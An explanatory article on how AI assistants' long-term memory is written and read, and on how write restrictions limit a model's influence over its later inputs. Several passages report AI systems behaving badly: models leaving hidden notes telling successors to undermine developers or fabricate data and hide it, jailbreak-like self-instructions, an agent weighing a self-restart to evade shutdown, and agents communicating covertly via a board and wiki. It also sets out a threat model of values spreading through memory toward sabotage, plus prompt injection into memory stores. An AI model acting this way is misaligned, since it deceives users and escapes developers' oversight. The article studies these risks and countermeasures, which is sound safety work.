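# Read-only, human-curated and append-only memory for AI assistants

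## How an AI assistant's memory works and who can write to it

Long-term memory in an AI assistant is text or data that software keeps outside the language model and puts into the model's input in later conversations. The stored text might cover a user's diet, a software project's conventions or the mistakes an assistant made on its last attempt at a task. OpenAI's post *Dreaming* dates the first version of memory in ChatGPT to April 2024. *What We Risk When AI Systems Remember* (Ireri, 2025) dates the equivalent features at Google, xAI and Anthropic to 2025.

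Memory designs differ in who has write access, meaning who can add, change or delete entries. Some assistants write and delete their own notes. Other systems allow only people or a second program to do so, and some let nobody alter an entry once it is stored. Whoever writes the memory has some influence over what the assistant does later, because stored text affects its behaviour.

### Weights, context window and session

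A language model is a neural network, and its weights are the numbers that training has set. Conversations don't change these weights, so the model that answers on Friday has the same weights as on Monday, unless the company has released a new version in between.

A model's input varies from one response to the next. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a developer documentation page, defines the context window as all the text a model can reference when it generates a response, including the response itself. An assistant can refer to an earlier message in the same conversation because the software sends the whole conversation again with each new message. Once the conversation ends, the software stops sending it, and the next one starts without it. A session is one such conversation or task, and all that remains from it afterwards is what a program has stored elsewhere.

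Recent Claude models have context windows of up to a million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A large window gives the model more room to work in during a session. However, the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a longer window doesn't store anything between sessions, select from months of history, or provide a way to delete entries or restrict access to them. A developer could fill the window with old conversations, but Anthropic reports that accuracy and recall get worse as the number of tokens grows.

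An assistant's memory store sits outside the model. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this external memory, in contrast to the internal memory of weights and temporary states. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) classifies memory by where the information persists, so text from a database still counts as external memory when software copies it into the prompt. Researchers have also built systems that train new experience into the weights after release, but those updates are hard to trace to a single experience and hard to undo. A person can open a text file, find the entry and correct it. Software can also block the model from changing the file, which is possible only because the file is separate from the model.

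### One fact from writing to use

If a user asks for a week of dinners and mentions being vegetarian, that fact must pass through four steps to affect a conversation next month: writing, storage, retrieval and use.

LangChain makes tools for building agents, which are assistants that carry out tasks as well as talk. Its *Hot Path Quickstart Guide* distinguishes notes that the agent saves itself during the conversation, "in the hot path", from memories that a background process extracts. When the agent saves a note itself, the model outputs both the dinner plan and a request to create a file with the line "The user is vegetarian." The model can access the memory store only through such requests. Under Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a feature that developers can build into their own products, the developer's application receives each request, runs it and returns the result. The surrounding software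 therefore controls writing, and a developer can remove the model's ability to write without changing the model.

An assistant may save something slightly different from what the user said. The reporter in Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) once asked for a vegetarian meal plan without lentils, and ChatGPT has since remembered that the reporter does not care for lentils. This may well be accurate, but it generalizes from a request about one meal plan. If someone asked for a vegetarian menu because their guests were vegetarian, the same kind of inference would produce a plausible but false memory that the user is vegetarian.

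Storage is the dull part. The line sits in a file or a database until some process changes it or reads it.

Retrieval means selecting stored entries and placing them in the model's input. The simplest method is to select every entry. Letta's *Memory blocks (core memory)*, the documentation of another platform for building agents, describes software that puts labelled blocks of text at the start of the prompt in every session. One sample block records that the user is called Alice, works as a software engineer and prefers concise answers. With Anthropic's memory tool, the model instead requests a list of the files in its memory directory and then opens the ones it needs. Anthropic adds an instruction to the prompt to check that directory before doing anything else.

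Larger stores often use similarity search. Software converts each entry into a list of numbers (a vector) so that texts with similar meanings get nearby vectors. It converts the user's new message the same way, finds the handful of entries with the nearest vectors, and adds their text to the prompt. Nearness only approximates relevance. Huang and colleagues note that a poor ranking brings in irrelevant entries, which act as noise. An old entry can also rank so low that it is never retrieved again, which *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* calls "functional forgetting". A request for lunch ideas will probably retrieve the vegetarian line, but a request for help choosing a cooking class might not. Write access determines what is in the store, but even a preserved entry has no effect if the search doesn't retrieve it.

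In the last step, the saved line is used. When the user asks for meal suggestions, the software inserts the line into the model's input, and the model generates dishes without meat. OpenAI describes a test of this kind for ChatGPT, in which a vegetarian user asks for meal prep suggestions. In the simple case, the model receives the line without the conversation behind it. Unless the entry records whether the user stated the fact or a model inferred it, the input doesn't show which happened.

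### Five designs

The vegetarian line could enter memory under any of five designs, which differ in who writes or in what a writer may do.

| Design | Who writes | What can happen to an old entry |
|---|---|---|
| Self-editing memory | The working model itself | The model can rewrite or delete it |
| Separate summarizer | Another model or process, which alone turns past sessions into entries | The summarizer can revise or drop it |
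| Human-curated memory | People, or a model whose proposals a person approves | People can change it or approve a change |
| Read-only memory | Somebody or something other than the working model | It can change, but never through the model's outputs |
| Append-only memory | Any writer the developer allows | It stays as it is |

Self-editing memory restricts the model least. Anthropic's tool lets the model create, rename and delete files, replace text and insert lines. In the documentation's example of a replacement, the user's favourite colour changes from blue to green, and the file no longer mentions blue. By default, the agent can also edit Letta's blocks.

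With a separate summarizer, a background process writes memory entries from past sessions, and the assistant that talks to the user writes none. OpenAI calls the process that curates ChatGPT's memory in this way "dreaming". In its example, the process changes an entry about an upcoming trip to Singapore to the past tense once the trip is over. The summarizer's source material still includes what the assistant said, so the assistant's words can still affect the entries.

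People can write memory too. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* documents a service in which developers load a store with reference material before any agent runs, and later review the entries and correct bad ones. Such a store is human-curated only if people write every entry or approve it before it is stored. Many products let users clean up entries afterwards, but the model is still the one writing them.

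In the same Anthropic service, a developer can attach a store to a session with `read_only` access, and the file system then rejects any attempt to write. But the setting applies only to that session. Another session may have `read_write` access to the same store, and what an agent writes there can later appear in the read-only session. A memory is read-only in the strict sense only if no model output ever changes it, even indirectly. Letta's example of a read-only block, a fixed list of company policies, meets that standard as long as people write the list without drawing on what the agent produced.

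Append-only memory restricts what changes can be made, while the other four designs restrict who can make them. New entries can be added, but existing ones cannot be altered or removed. The design does not specify who can add entries. An assistant that manages its own append-only memory cannot erase "The user is vegetarian", but it can add "The user eats meat" below it, along with anything else it generates.

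These limits apply to different things, so developers combine them. Anthropic allows up to eight stores in one session, each with its own access setting. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* gives the example of an organisation-wide store that agents can only read, alongside stores for individual users that they can both read and write. When a store has outgrown its purpose, Anthropic suggests attaching it as read-only and giving the agent a new one for new material.

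The service also keeps an unchangeable copy of every version of every entry, for at least 30 days. That looks like append-only memory but does a different job. An ordinary read returns the latest version, so the old copies let a person find out who changed what and put it back, while the agent goes on working from the edited text. (Developers can also scrub sensitive content out of the old copies.)

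### Raw records and notes

An append-only store may hold raw records or notes. A raw record is the stored transcript or action log of a session, such as a message asking for a week of dinners, with its date and the assistant's reply. A note is a statement that a model derives from that record, such as "The user is vegetarian." Consolidation is the process of turning records into notes, or notes into shorter notes and general lessons.

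Huang and colleagues describe systems that keep two kinds of memory. One is a list of separate facts, which the system can insert, update and delete. The other is a chronological ledger of timestamped events.

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* describes the tradeoff between records and notes. A record keeps the circumstances, so a person or a model can later check a belief against its evidence. However, it is long, takes a lot of work to search, and includes many details irrelevant to the task. A note takes little space and applies to many situations, but one written too early may turn a coincidence into a general claim. It also tends to lose when the claim held and how certain it was. Existing stores often keep the claim and drop the link to the sessions that supported it. If the record itself is gone, later consolidation can't reliably recover what the note left out.

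An append-only store of transcripts preserves what the user and the assistant said, including the assistant's mistakes, while an append-only store of notes preserves a model's interpretation, even if it is wrong. A true note can also go out of date. If a user recorded as a strict vegetarian starts eating fish, a self-editing assistant replaces the old note and loses the evidence that the user was ever a strict vegetarian. An append-only store adds a second note that contradicts the first, and the assistant's answer then depends on which note the software retrieves and whether the notes are dated. Experimental results about "append-only memory" are therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the store held transcripts or notes.

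### Why limit writing at all

There are three reasons to limit what a model can write to its memory. First, the model later reads what it writes as input, so write access lets it shape its own behaviour without any change to its weights. Second, errors build up. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* discusses this as "memory pollution", in which a mistake made when writing a memory degrades later behaviour, and repeated retrieval and consolidation may reinforce it. Third, a web page or document can contain instructions aimed at the model (a prompt injection). In a June 2026 edition of its memory documentation, Anthropic warned developers that a successful injection could write malicious text into a store, which later sessions would then read as trusted memory.

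These reasons do not all call for the same limit. An append-only rule stops a model from hiding what it did by changing or deleting earlier entries, but it doesn't prevent the first bad entry. A person who approves each entry may catch an obvious attack but miss a slightly wrong summary of the user's diet, especially after approving dozens of other entries that day. Strictly read-only memory prevents all three dangers insofar as they come from the model's own writing, but the user then has to mention being vegetarian every time or wait for somebody to enter it. This limitation matters more in longer work, because an agent that cannot store what went wrong is liable to repeat it.

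The store is also only one influence path, meaning any route by which a model's actions in one session change what it reads in a later one. Each design therefore raises two questions: whether limiting write access stops a model from shaping what it later reads or only narrows and delays that influence, and what the assistant loses in exchange.

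## What it takes to stop a model shaping its later inputs

A model can affect its later inputs without editing a file, because other programs and people read its output and some of them then write to memory. Removing the model's write access blocks only the most direct route. A little notation makes the others easier to find.

### The loop

Let M(t) be the memory at the start of session t, o(t) what the assistant outputs during that session, and u(t) what the user types. An update procedure U combines them into the memory for the next session:

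M(t+1) = U(M(t), o(t), u(t))

When the next session begins, a retrieval procedure R takes a query q (the user's new message, for instance) and selects the entries that go into the model's context:

C(t+1) = R(q, M(t+1))

The model reads C(t+1) and generates o(t+1), which goes into the next update.

The designs differ in U. In a self-editing memory, U carries out any write and delete requests in o(t). With a separate summarizer, U is another model, and in a human-curated memory, a person's decision is part of U. The append-only rule requires every entry in M(t) to remain in M(t+1), but it doesn't restrict o(t).

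Memory is read-only in the strict sense only if U does not depend on o(t), either directly or through u(t). If a different reply from the assistant in the same session could change the next session's memory, there is an influence path.

The dependence through u(t) is easy to overlook. Suppose software saves only what users type. If the assistant suggests an aubergine curry and the user answers "I can't stand aubergine", the software stores that sentence. The memory contains none of the assistant's words, but the entry wouldn't exist if the assistant had suggested a risotto.

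Few useful memories pass this test. A fixed list of company policies does, but if an employee adds a rule because the assistant gave a customer a bad answer, the list then depends on o(t). Such updates are hardly dangerous, and they are probably the best reason to have an employee maintain the list. Strict read-only memory rules out even corrections that people make in response to the assistant's mistakes, so in practice the question is usually how much the assistant's outputs can still influence its memory.

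### The paths that stay open

A separate summarizer still reads what the assistant said, so it may record the assistant's wrong guess about a user as a fact. It might also treat a sentence in the transcript as an instruction.

The assistant can also influence memory by leading the user to say something. If it asks "Shall I keep everything vegetarian from now on?" and the user types "sure", memory now holds a standing preference that the user agreed to. This can happen in any design that stores anything users say, and even when users write the memory file by hand, if they do so after talking to the assistant.

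When a person approves each entry, the model still decides what to propose, how to word it and how many proposals to send. Even a reviewer who rejects every bad proposal can't approve one that the model never made.

An append-only store of transcripts keeps the assistant's past behaviour, which the model reads as an example in later sessions. DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, suggests that recalled episodes could together override a model's safety training, just as a long list of examples in a prompt sometimes does. The model can also follow the example of ordinary errors in the transcripts and repeat them.

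A model that opens files or writes its own search queries chooses what it reads, even from a store that never changes. The effect of that choice normally ends with the session. It carries over to later sessions if the software ranks entries by when the model last read them, or if an earlier output shapes a later query, for example when the user returns with a phrase the assistant suggested.

A model can also shape its later inputs through text stored outside M. An agent that works on a shared codebase can leave text there for a later session to find, whatever the rules of its memory store. In August 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board. MindStudio, a software vendor, says the board was improvised from places such as file and folder names. Agents can also leave text on public websites.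 According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German developer wiki, and OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites.

### How much, how long and past whom

Three yardsticks make the open paths comparable: how much can pass, how long it takes, and who filters it.

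| Path | How much can pass | How long it takes | Who filters it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own edits | Any text that fits | Until the next session | Nobody, unless the developer adds a check |
| Text a summarizer reads | Whatever the summary keeps | Until the summarizer next runs | The summarizer |
| What the user is led to say | A few facts or preferences | One exchange, plus the time to save it | The user, usually without knowing it |
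| Proposals to a reviewer | Whatever the reviewer approves | As long as the review takes | The reviewer |
| Behaviour kept in records | Whole transcripts | Until a later session retrieves them | The retrieval software |
| Retrieval | No new text, only a choice among entries | Often immediate | The ranking rule |

A filter that stops most unwanted notes is still likely to miss at least one if there are many. Suppose a model produces 100 unwanted notes over a few months and a filter has an independent 95% chance of stopping each one. On average five get through, and the chance that at least one does is 1 - 0.95^100, or about 99.4%. With ten notes, that chance is about 40%. To keep it under 1% for 100 notes, the filter would have to stop about 99.99% of unwanted notes.

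Real filters make correlated errors. If the 100 notes are near copies and the filter treats them all alike, the chance that any gets through falls to 5%, but then all 100 do, so the average is still five. The problem is worse if whoever writes the notes can see which ones the filter rejected and reword them, because the filter's 95% catch rate then drops.

A filter works much better if somebody responds to the first rejected note by halting all writing and investigating. An unwanted note then gets in only if it comes before that first rejection. The probability that at least one gets in is 5%, and the probability that two or more do is 0.25%. Without that response, the same filter let something through 99.4% of the time. But a filter that wrongly rejects one harmless note in a hundred would trigger an investigation about once every hundred harmless notes, and people would presumably soon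 stop investigating.

### Ability and incentive

An open path gives a model the ability to shape its later inputs. Whether it tends to do so depends on training.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied this with much simpler learning systems. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's inputs that its own behaviour causes. The paper's example is a news recommender that its developers score on how well it predicts clicks. The recommender can raise its score by predicting more accurately, or by changing its audience into people who are easier to predict.

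In their terms, an incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn that behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* if it wouldn't. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way.

In one of Krueger and colleagues' tests, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next step's reward by a full point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages -0.5. But the agents were trained only on the current step's reward, which is always higher for defecting, and simple learning algorithms learned to defect.

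Then they added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. The rewards stayed the same, but the agents now often cooperated with their future selves, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, sometimes failed the test even without population-based training. In three of five runs, the agents kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time.

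The policy in this test was a single number, so the rates are not evidence about language models, but the distinction between an absent incentive and a hidden one still applies. Writing a note for a later session is a bit like cooperating, since it takes effort now and brings a benefit later. If memory is strictly read-only, no such benefit can come through memory, so the incentive is absent. If the model can influence memory and the developer scores each session separately, the incentive may be present but hidden. Scoring whole projects that span many sessions could then reveal it, even if the memory system stays the same.

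Krueger and colleagues add that a behaviour may still happen incidentally after the incentive for it is removed. A model with nothing to gain from a false note can still save one by mistake.

One remedy, context swapping, rotates learners through copies of the environment so that a different learner benefits from each investment. In simple tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to near its ordinary level, except in one setting where it remained as high as 20%. It did not work well in a simulated news recommender. It's also hard to see how it would transfer to an assistant's memory, because it relies on the learners competing, and copies of one deployed model share the same weights.

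### Two proposals for safer memory

DeChant, a computer scientist at Columbia University, writes about episodic memory, an agent's memory of particular events it took part in. DeChant proposes that people should be able to interpret these memories, users should be able to add and delete them, the format should let users detach them from the rest of the system, and agents should not be able to edit them.

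DeChant writes that an agent "should not be able to add, delete, or change its memories", but accepts that creating a memory involves a kind of editing, and asks that the agent leave it alone afterwards. If the agent itself turns an episode into an entry, the memory is append-only, with deletion rights for users. If a separate recorder does it, the agent has no write access, but the entry still describes what the agent did and so depends on o(t). The memory isn't strictly read-only in either case.

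DeChant proposes a ban on later edits to keep memories accurate. If an agent's reward depends on a performance figure that it reports from memory, it may get more reward by altering the memory than by acting differently. The ban addresses this problem, but it doesn't help when the agent misunderstands an accurate memory. In DeChant's example, a household robot sees its owner go next door to borrow sugar and later tries the same thing while baking, without understanding that the neighbour had let the owner in. The remedy in such cases is to let the user delete episodes. DeChant argues that an agent's own history is easier to keep from it than almost any other information, because the history isn't on the internet.

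*The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, a 2025 post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes how misaligned values could gradually strengthen through a model's memory. Its hypothetical model dislikes, in some contexts, how its developer handles AI welfare. The model usually does something trivial about this, but occasionally it writes a note, in a memory format people can't read, that makes later instances more inclined to care about the issue. Over many sessions, the preference could become strong enough to motivate sabotage, such as secretly tampering with the training data of future models.

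Values that favour long-term influence are more likely than others to end up in memory, because they give a model a reason to pass them on. A test before release could miss the problem because the memory that causes it doesn't exist yet, and testers can't easily simulate the long chain of sessions that would produce it.

A filter that misses some notes could still help, because such notes spread only if each one that gets in leads, on average, to more than one other that also gets in. If the filter stops 95% of them, each note that gets in would have to prompt more than twenty further attempts on average. This assumes that later notes don't get better at passing the filter, but Redwood Research worries that they might when the spread is intentional.

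The post lists five countermeasures aimed at this threat:

- Use the model itself, which started out mostly well behaved. It can help build test memories with harmful notes in them, or report signs of spread in the real one. It may stop reporting once it agrees with what it reads.
- Repeat the safety audits during deployment. These take a lot of resources, and the audit team may already be busy with the next model.
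- Make the system depend less on memory, with separate memory banks, some instances that have none, and periodic deletion or resets.
- Monitor the model with a copy that doesn't read the same memories. The copy may miss a bad action because it lacks the context, and it costs more to run.
- Keep memory in readable text. This may put a developer at a competitive disadvantage, and a model could still hide messages in ordinary-looking prose.

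None of these measures makes memory read-only. Redwood Research expects that self-reporting, repeated audits and a monitor without the memories could remove much of the risk while reducing capabilities only slightly. It doesn't make that claim about the two measures that change the memory itself, which are using separate or periodically deleted stores and keeping memories as readable text. Redwood also calls the risk "currently speculative" because, when the post was written, nobody had seen a clear example and it wasn't certain what kind of memory such values would spread through.

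### Notes that models left for later instances

Developers have reported some cases that come close. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 (the safety report published with the model) describes tests of an early version by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. In some tests, the model tried to leave hidden notes to future instances of itself to undermine its developers' intentions. Apollo thought the attempts would probably have failed in practice. In most of its tests, Apollo told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and this version had a serious known problem with obeying harmful instructions of that sort. Anthropic had no results on the same tests for the final model, but believed, based on similar scenarios, that the behaviour had fallen to the level of other models. The finding is therefore decent evidence of what the early version could do under heavy prompting, but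 weak evidence of what the released model does.

OpenAI's disclosure involves more ordinary tasks. *OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026) dates it to September 16, 2026. When a task outgrows the context window, the model summarizes the work so far and continues from that summary in a fresh context, a process OpenAI calls compaction. It works within one long task, so it isn't long-term memory, but the loop is the same, with context windows in place of sessions.

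During training, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes used these summaries to tell its successor to hide things. Libero's *Non dire cosa è successo* reports one case in which the model couldn't find the historical figures a user wanted in a financial model. In its summary, it suggested making up plausible values for 2024 and added "Be transparent only if asked". In another case, it noticed that its sources for a supplier directory didn't match their labels, and wrote "Do not mention in final unless needed". OpenAI found such instructions in 2.15% of the summaries it examined from that training run.

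OpenAI found 27 summaries in which an unreleased model from the Astra family had written instructions that resembled jailbreaks. A Russian news report, *OpenAI обнаружила, как невыпущенная Astra сама писала себе инструкции для обхода ограничений* (2026), describes three. While checking whether a library held certain books, the model added a "BREACH ALERT" to its summary with an instruction to ignore the developer's messages. In the next context, it recognised the instruction as untrusted and kept checking for the books. During a coding task, the model wrote in a persona free of any duties as an assistant, which it also ignored in the next context. The third summary came from a review of research on treating uterine fibroids. It limited the response to 30 words and banned tools and sources. The model obeyed in the next context, writing a short refusal instead of the review.

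In two of the three cases, the only effective filter was the model that read the note. The behaviour was rare. When OpenAI regenerated the summaries from the start, the instructions never came back, and when it regenerated them from the point where the instructions had begun, they came back less than 1% of the time. The 27 cases coincided with a fault that made the model keep writing after a summary should have ended, and OpenAI suspects a connection but hasn't shown one.

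The two sets of notes probably have different causes. GPT-5.6 Sol seems to have been following an incentive, since a finished workbook may well have scored better than one with an honest gap. Libero reports that OpenAI responded by improving the grading systems it uses in reinforcement learning, which fits this explanation. That changes the incentive but leaves the model able to shape its later inputs. A grading incentive seems less likely to explain the Astra notes, and better grading less likely to prevent them, at least in the case of the note that wrecked the medical review.

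A ban on notes from a model to its successor would block welcome notes too. The Russian business outlet Инк reports that an internal OpenAI model, working as a researcher's assistant, read on Slack that an update might shut its instance down. It considered scheduling an outside job to restart itself, dropped the idea, saved handover notes and told the researcher. The account is OpenAI's own, and nobody has checked it independently, but the notes sound like what a good colleague would leave.

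In its coding tool Codex, OpenAI now lets GPT-6 Astra keep such notes across context windows, because repeated compaction tends to lose details such as why a fix failed. An unwanted instruction in those notes would presumably survive longer too.

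## Generative Agents: a memory that changes when it is read

A memory can change without anyone editing its text. *Generative Agents* (Park, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example, a simulated town called Smallville in which a version of ChatGPT plays 25 inhabitants. One of them, Isabella, starts out intending to hold a Valentine's Day party at the café where she works. She invites people as she meets them, and five characters turn up on time.

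Each character has a memory stream, a list of short sentences about what it has perceived, planned and concluded. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) describes the stream as an append-only log and reports that most retrieval-based memories still use its scoring. The sentences stay the same, but each entry also has two timestamps, which record when the software created it and when it was last retrieved. Each retrieval overwrites the second timestamp, which affects what the software retrieves next.

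### How the stream ranks its entries

A stream soon grows too long for the prompt, so the software scores every entry and inserts the highest-scoring ones that fit. The score has three components:

- Recency falls by 0.5% for each hour of game time since the last retrieval, so after h hours it is 0.995^h.
- Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10 that the model assigns when the software creates the entry. Cleaning a room gets a 2, and asking a crush out gets an 8.
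- Relevance is the similarity between the entry's vector and the vector of a query about the current situation.

The software rescales each component so that it runs from 0 to 1, and adds the three with equal weight.

Suppose Isabella's stream contains two offers of help with the party, one from Maria and one from Tom. They are equally important and equally relevant to the question of who could decorate the café. The software last retrieved Maria's offer 10 hours ago and Tom's 200 hours ago, so Maria's has a recency of 0.995^10 ≈ 0.95 and Tom's has 0.995^200 ≈ 0.37. These are the values before rescaling, which can only widen the gap. If the prompt has room for only one offer, Maria's goes in, and its recency returns to 1. If the same question comes up a day later, Maria's offer has a recency of 0.89 and Tom's has 0.33.

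If recency counted from creation instead, two offers made on the same afternoon would stay tied on recency however often the software retrieved either one. Under the actual rule, the entry that was retrieved once has an advantage the next time. Tom's offer can still rank higher if a later query is much closer to it, or if the model rated it as far more important. If the store's entries cover the full range of both scales, his offer would need about five extra points of importance to make up the original gap.

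In the notation of the previous section, the retrieval procedure R now returns both the context C and a slightly different memory M. Banning the model from adding, editing or deleting entries wouldn't prevent this change, because the software writes the timestamp.

How much influence this gives the model depends on who writes the queries, and in Smallville the model writes some of them. When the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happens two or three times per game day, the software shows the model the 100 latest records, asks for three high-level questions about them, and uses those questions as queries. The model draws conclusions from the retrieved entries, and the software adds the conclusions to the stream. The model's questions therefore determine which old entries get a fresh timestamp and what the new entries are about.

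Such a loop doesn't have to keep reinforcing itself. *When to Forget* (2026) simulated a system that retrieves memories with higher scores more often, and lowers a memory's score when it leads to a failure. After 10,000 episodes, the scores were about as accurate as when retrieval ignored them (0.895 to 0.899 on the paper's measure, against 0.890). Bad memories that were retrieved often led to more failures, so their scores fell. The simulated world never changed, so the result may not hold in one that does. Recency in Smallville has no such correction, because retrieving an entry refreshes it whether or not the entry helped.

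*MEMOIR* (2026) raises a memory's importance according to how many words from the model's answer also appear in it. Memories that the system already retrieves therefore get more chances to gain importance. The paper acknowledges this and adds a bonus for entries that the system has rarely retrieved, but the model's own wording still affects the scores.

### Choosing what to read from a store that never changes

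Now suppose that reading changes nothing: no timestamps, no scores, and the same text before and after. As the previous section noted, a model that writes its own search queries still chooses what it reads. If a search returns 5 entries out of 1,000, the number of possible sets is

(1000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) ≈ 8 × 10^12

The base-2 logarithm of this number is about 43, so the model can convey up to 43 bits of information by choosing what one search returns, roughly as much as in five typed characters. Similarity search gives the model less choice than that, because entries with similar meanings tend to come up together and there may be no query that returns a particular set. A model that opens files by name can choose any set.

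The model's choice can have a large effect even though forty-three bits is little next to a written note, because the number measures only how many options the model has. Suppose the store contains "The user is a strict vegetarian" from January and "The user ordered the sea bass and loved it" from June. A search for "dietary restrictions" may retrieve only the first, and a search for "restaurant meals the user enjoyed" only the second, so the assistant could suggest different dinners depending on which search it ran.

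The choice reaches later sessions only if some trace of the search survives and something uses it. There are four likely traces.

Smallville keeps access statistics. *Memory dreaming*, a documentation page for the AI agent program OpenClaw, describes a system that goes further. It records every search hit with its score, its query and a running count. A background process uses these records to decide which short-term notes to copy into MEMORY.md, the long-term memory file. In an April 2026 edition of the page, 35% of the decision depended on how often searches had found a note, 35% on how well the note had matched them, and the remaining 30% on the variety of queries and the recency of the hits. All four factors depend on what somebody searched for, so an agent that keeps searching for a note makes it more likely to be copied into long-term memory. OpenClaw leaves this feature off by default.

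Reading can also change a memory system that caches search results. Some systems have a language model judge how relevant each candidate entry is to a query before they pick the final few. *The Retriever Should Remember* (2026) proposes keeping these judgements in a table, with a row for each memory and a column for each query, so that later searches can use them. The judgements made for an odd query would then stay in the table and could affect later searches.

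The system may also keep the queries. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists retrieval queries and memory operations among the contents of agent traces, which developers use for debugging and audits. A trace carries the model's choice forward if the software builds new queries from old ones. If only people read the trace, it doesn't do so unless somebody changes the system because of it.

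Finally, a transcript may contain both search results and an answer based on them. When the software stores that transcript, it saves a second copy of the entries the model picked, along with the model's interpretation of them. This matters for any assistant that searches old conversations, as Claude does with a user's past chats.

By the measures in the previous section, these traces differ mostly in how much information they can carry. An access count changes only an entry's rank, whereas a transcript can contain new text.

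### The case for updating memory on every read

Some researchers want retrieval to change memory. Orogat and Mansour (2026), in *Is Agent Memory a Database?*, count read-only retrieval among the four recurring failures of current systems. In their example, a user asks about a project deadline every week, but the lookups don't change the entry. When the store fills up, the system evicts the deadline because of its age and keeps a note about lunch preferences, so it can't answer the next time the user asks.

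They propose giving each entry a salience score that rises with every retrieval and decays with disuse. As salience falls, the system first compresses the entry's history, then hides it, and eventually archives it. Repeated retrieval must make these steps less likely. Their prototype, MemState, raises the score in the same database transaction as the read. This shows that the design can be built, but they have yet to compare it with other memory systems, which they list as a next step, so whether it produces better answers remains open.

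*Retrieval-Driven Memory Reconsolidation for Long-Term LLM Agents* (2026) makes a related argument from neuroscience, where recalling a memory makes it temporarily unstable before the brain stores it again. The paper's system, REALM, stores memories as a graph and reorganizes the part that each retrieval activates. Retrieval can therefore change the connections between memories as well as their ranking.

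The deadline example is a good argument against evicting entries by age, but a weaker one for counting every read. A store that never evicts anything can't lose the deadline, although other entries may outrank it. The deadline is worth keeping because the user keeps asking about it, and the system could count those questions without also counting the lookups the model makes on its own initiative.

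Some evidence also suggests that retrieval is a poor sign of usefulness. In *Delivered, Not Used*, Xu, Li and Xu (2026) examined 8,000 recorded attempts at coding tasks by agents with three different memory systems. Most of the entries the agents received were irrelevant to their tasks, and the agents left 51% to 80% of the relevant ones unused, depending on the system. If these figures are typical, a rule that rewards every retrieved entry will mostly reward entries that didn't help. Rewarding only the entries the agent acted on would be more accurate, but it would give the agent's behaviour even more influence over what it reads later.

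Orogat and Mansour raise a separate problem with shared memory. If one customer's queries make a topic more salient, the topic can rank higher in another customer's search. The second customer may then learn something about the first one's interests, even if access controls protect the text.

### What NVIDIA's agents read

NVIDIA has published detailed figures on which memories a group of agents read. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents Native Python Object-Oriented Agents* (Furgale, Klingler and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework whose agents write their own memories and label each one on a scale from trivial to critical. The software inserts related memories before each turn, and the agent can search for more. As in Smallville, it ranks memories by a combination of relevance, recency and importance.

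They measured memory use on 25 games from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an agent must work out the rules of an unfamiliar game by playing it. Each game had its own agent and its own memory store. Of the 3,262 memories in these stores, only 632 (19%) ever appeared without the agent searching for them. The agents could find the rest by searching, and searches accounted for about two thirds of all memory appearances.

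The memories had an average importance of 6.1 on a scale of 0 to 10 when written. The average weighted by how often they appeared was 7.2 for memories the software inserted and 7.5 for those the agents searched for. Memories labelled "high" made up 61% of the memories stored and 91% of search results.

This shows that one word, chosen when an agent writes a memory, can affect what the agent reads for the rest of a game. It doesn't show that the agents were good at judging importance. As Furgale and colleagues note, the ranking formula includes the agents' labels, so highly rated memories come up more often by design. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) compares stored scores of this kind to a reward signal. Often the agent supplies the score itself, by grading its own work.

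The NVIDIA developers did guard against one feedback loop, in which the software's own choices would distort the record of what the agent finds useful. When the software inserts a memory unprompted, the memory's ranking score stays the same, and only a deliberate search by the agent raises it. A developer who wanted to limit the model's influence over its later inputs would probably do the opposite, because the model controls the searches. In these games the searches also affected what stayed in the store, because the software archived memories whose scores had decayed. By the end it had archived 45% of the records.

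### Taking the choice away

The simplest remedy is to keep access statistics out of the ranking. In Smallville, recency could count from the creation timestamp, which the stream already stores, so reading would leave every score unchanged. The drawback is that old facts would rank lower as they age, even if they remain useful. With a decay of 0.995 an hour, an entry's recency drops to 0.03 after 30 days, however often the character has needed it. A user's nut allergy shouldn't fade like that, so the system needs another way to keep important entries near the top, such as letting the user pin them. The system also loses a convenient signal for deciding what to archive. Developers can still record every access for their own use, as long as the ranking ignores the record.

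A stricter remedy is to build queries from the user's words alone. The model then can't steer the search by rewording it, although the user's words may respond to something the assistant said earlier. This method works poorly for a request like "Book the same place as last time," which doesn't contain the restaurant's name or even the word "restaurant". A model that writes its own queries can look for recent bookings, find the date of the last dinner, and then search for that evening. The method is also difficult to use for an agent on a long task, because the user may have typed only one sentence several hours ago.

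Smallville's agents would lose reflections in their present form, because the model writes the questions that reflections start from. In Park and colleagues' example, a user asks Klaus, a student, to choose a companion for an hour. With only raw observations, he picks Wolfgang, a neighbour he keeps passing in the dorm, but with reflections about his passion for research he picks Maria, who shares it.

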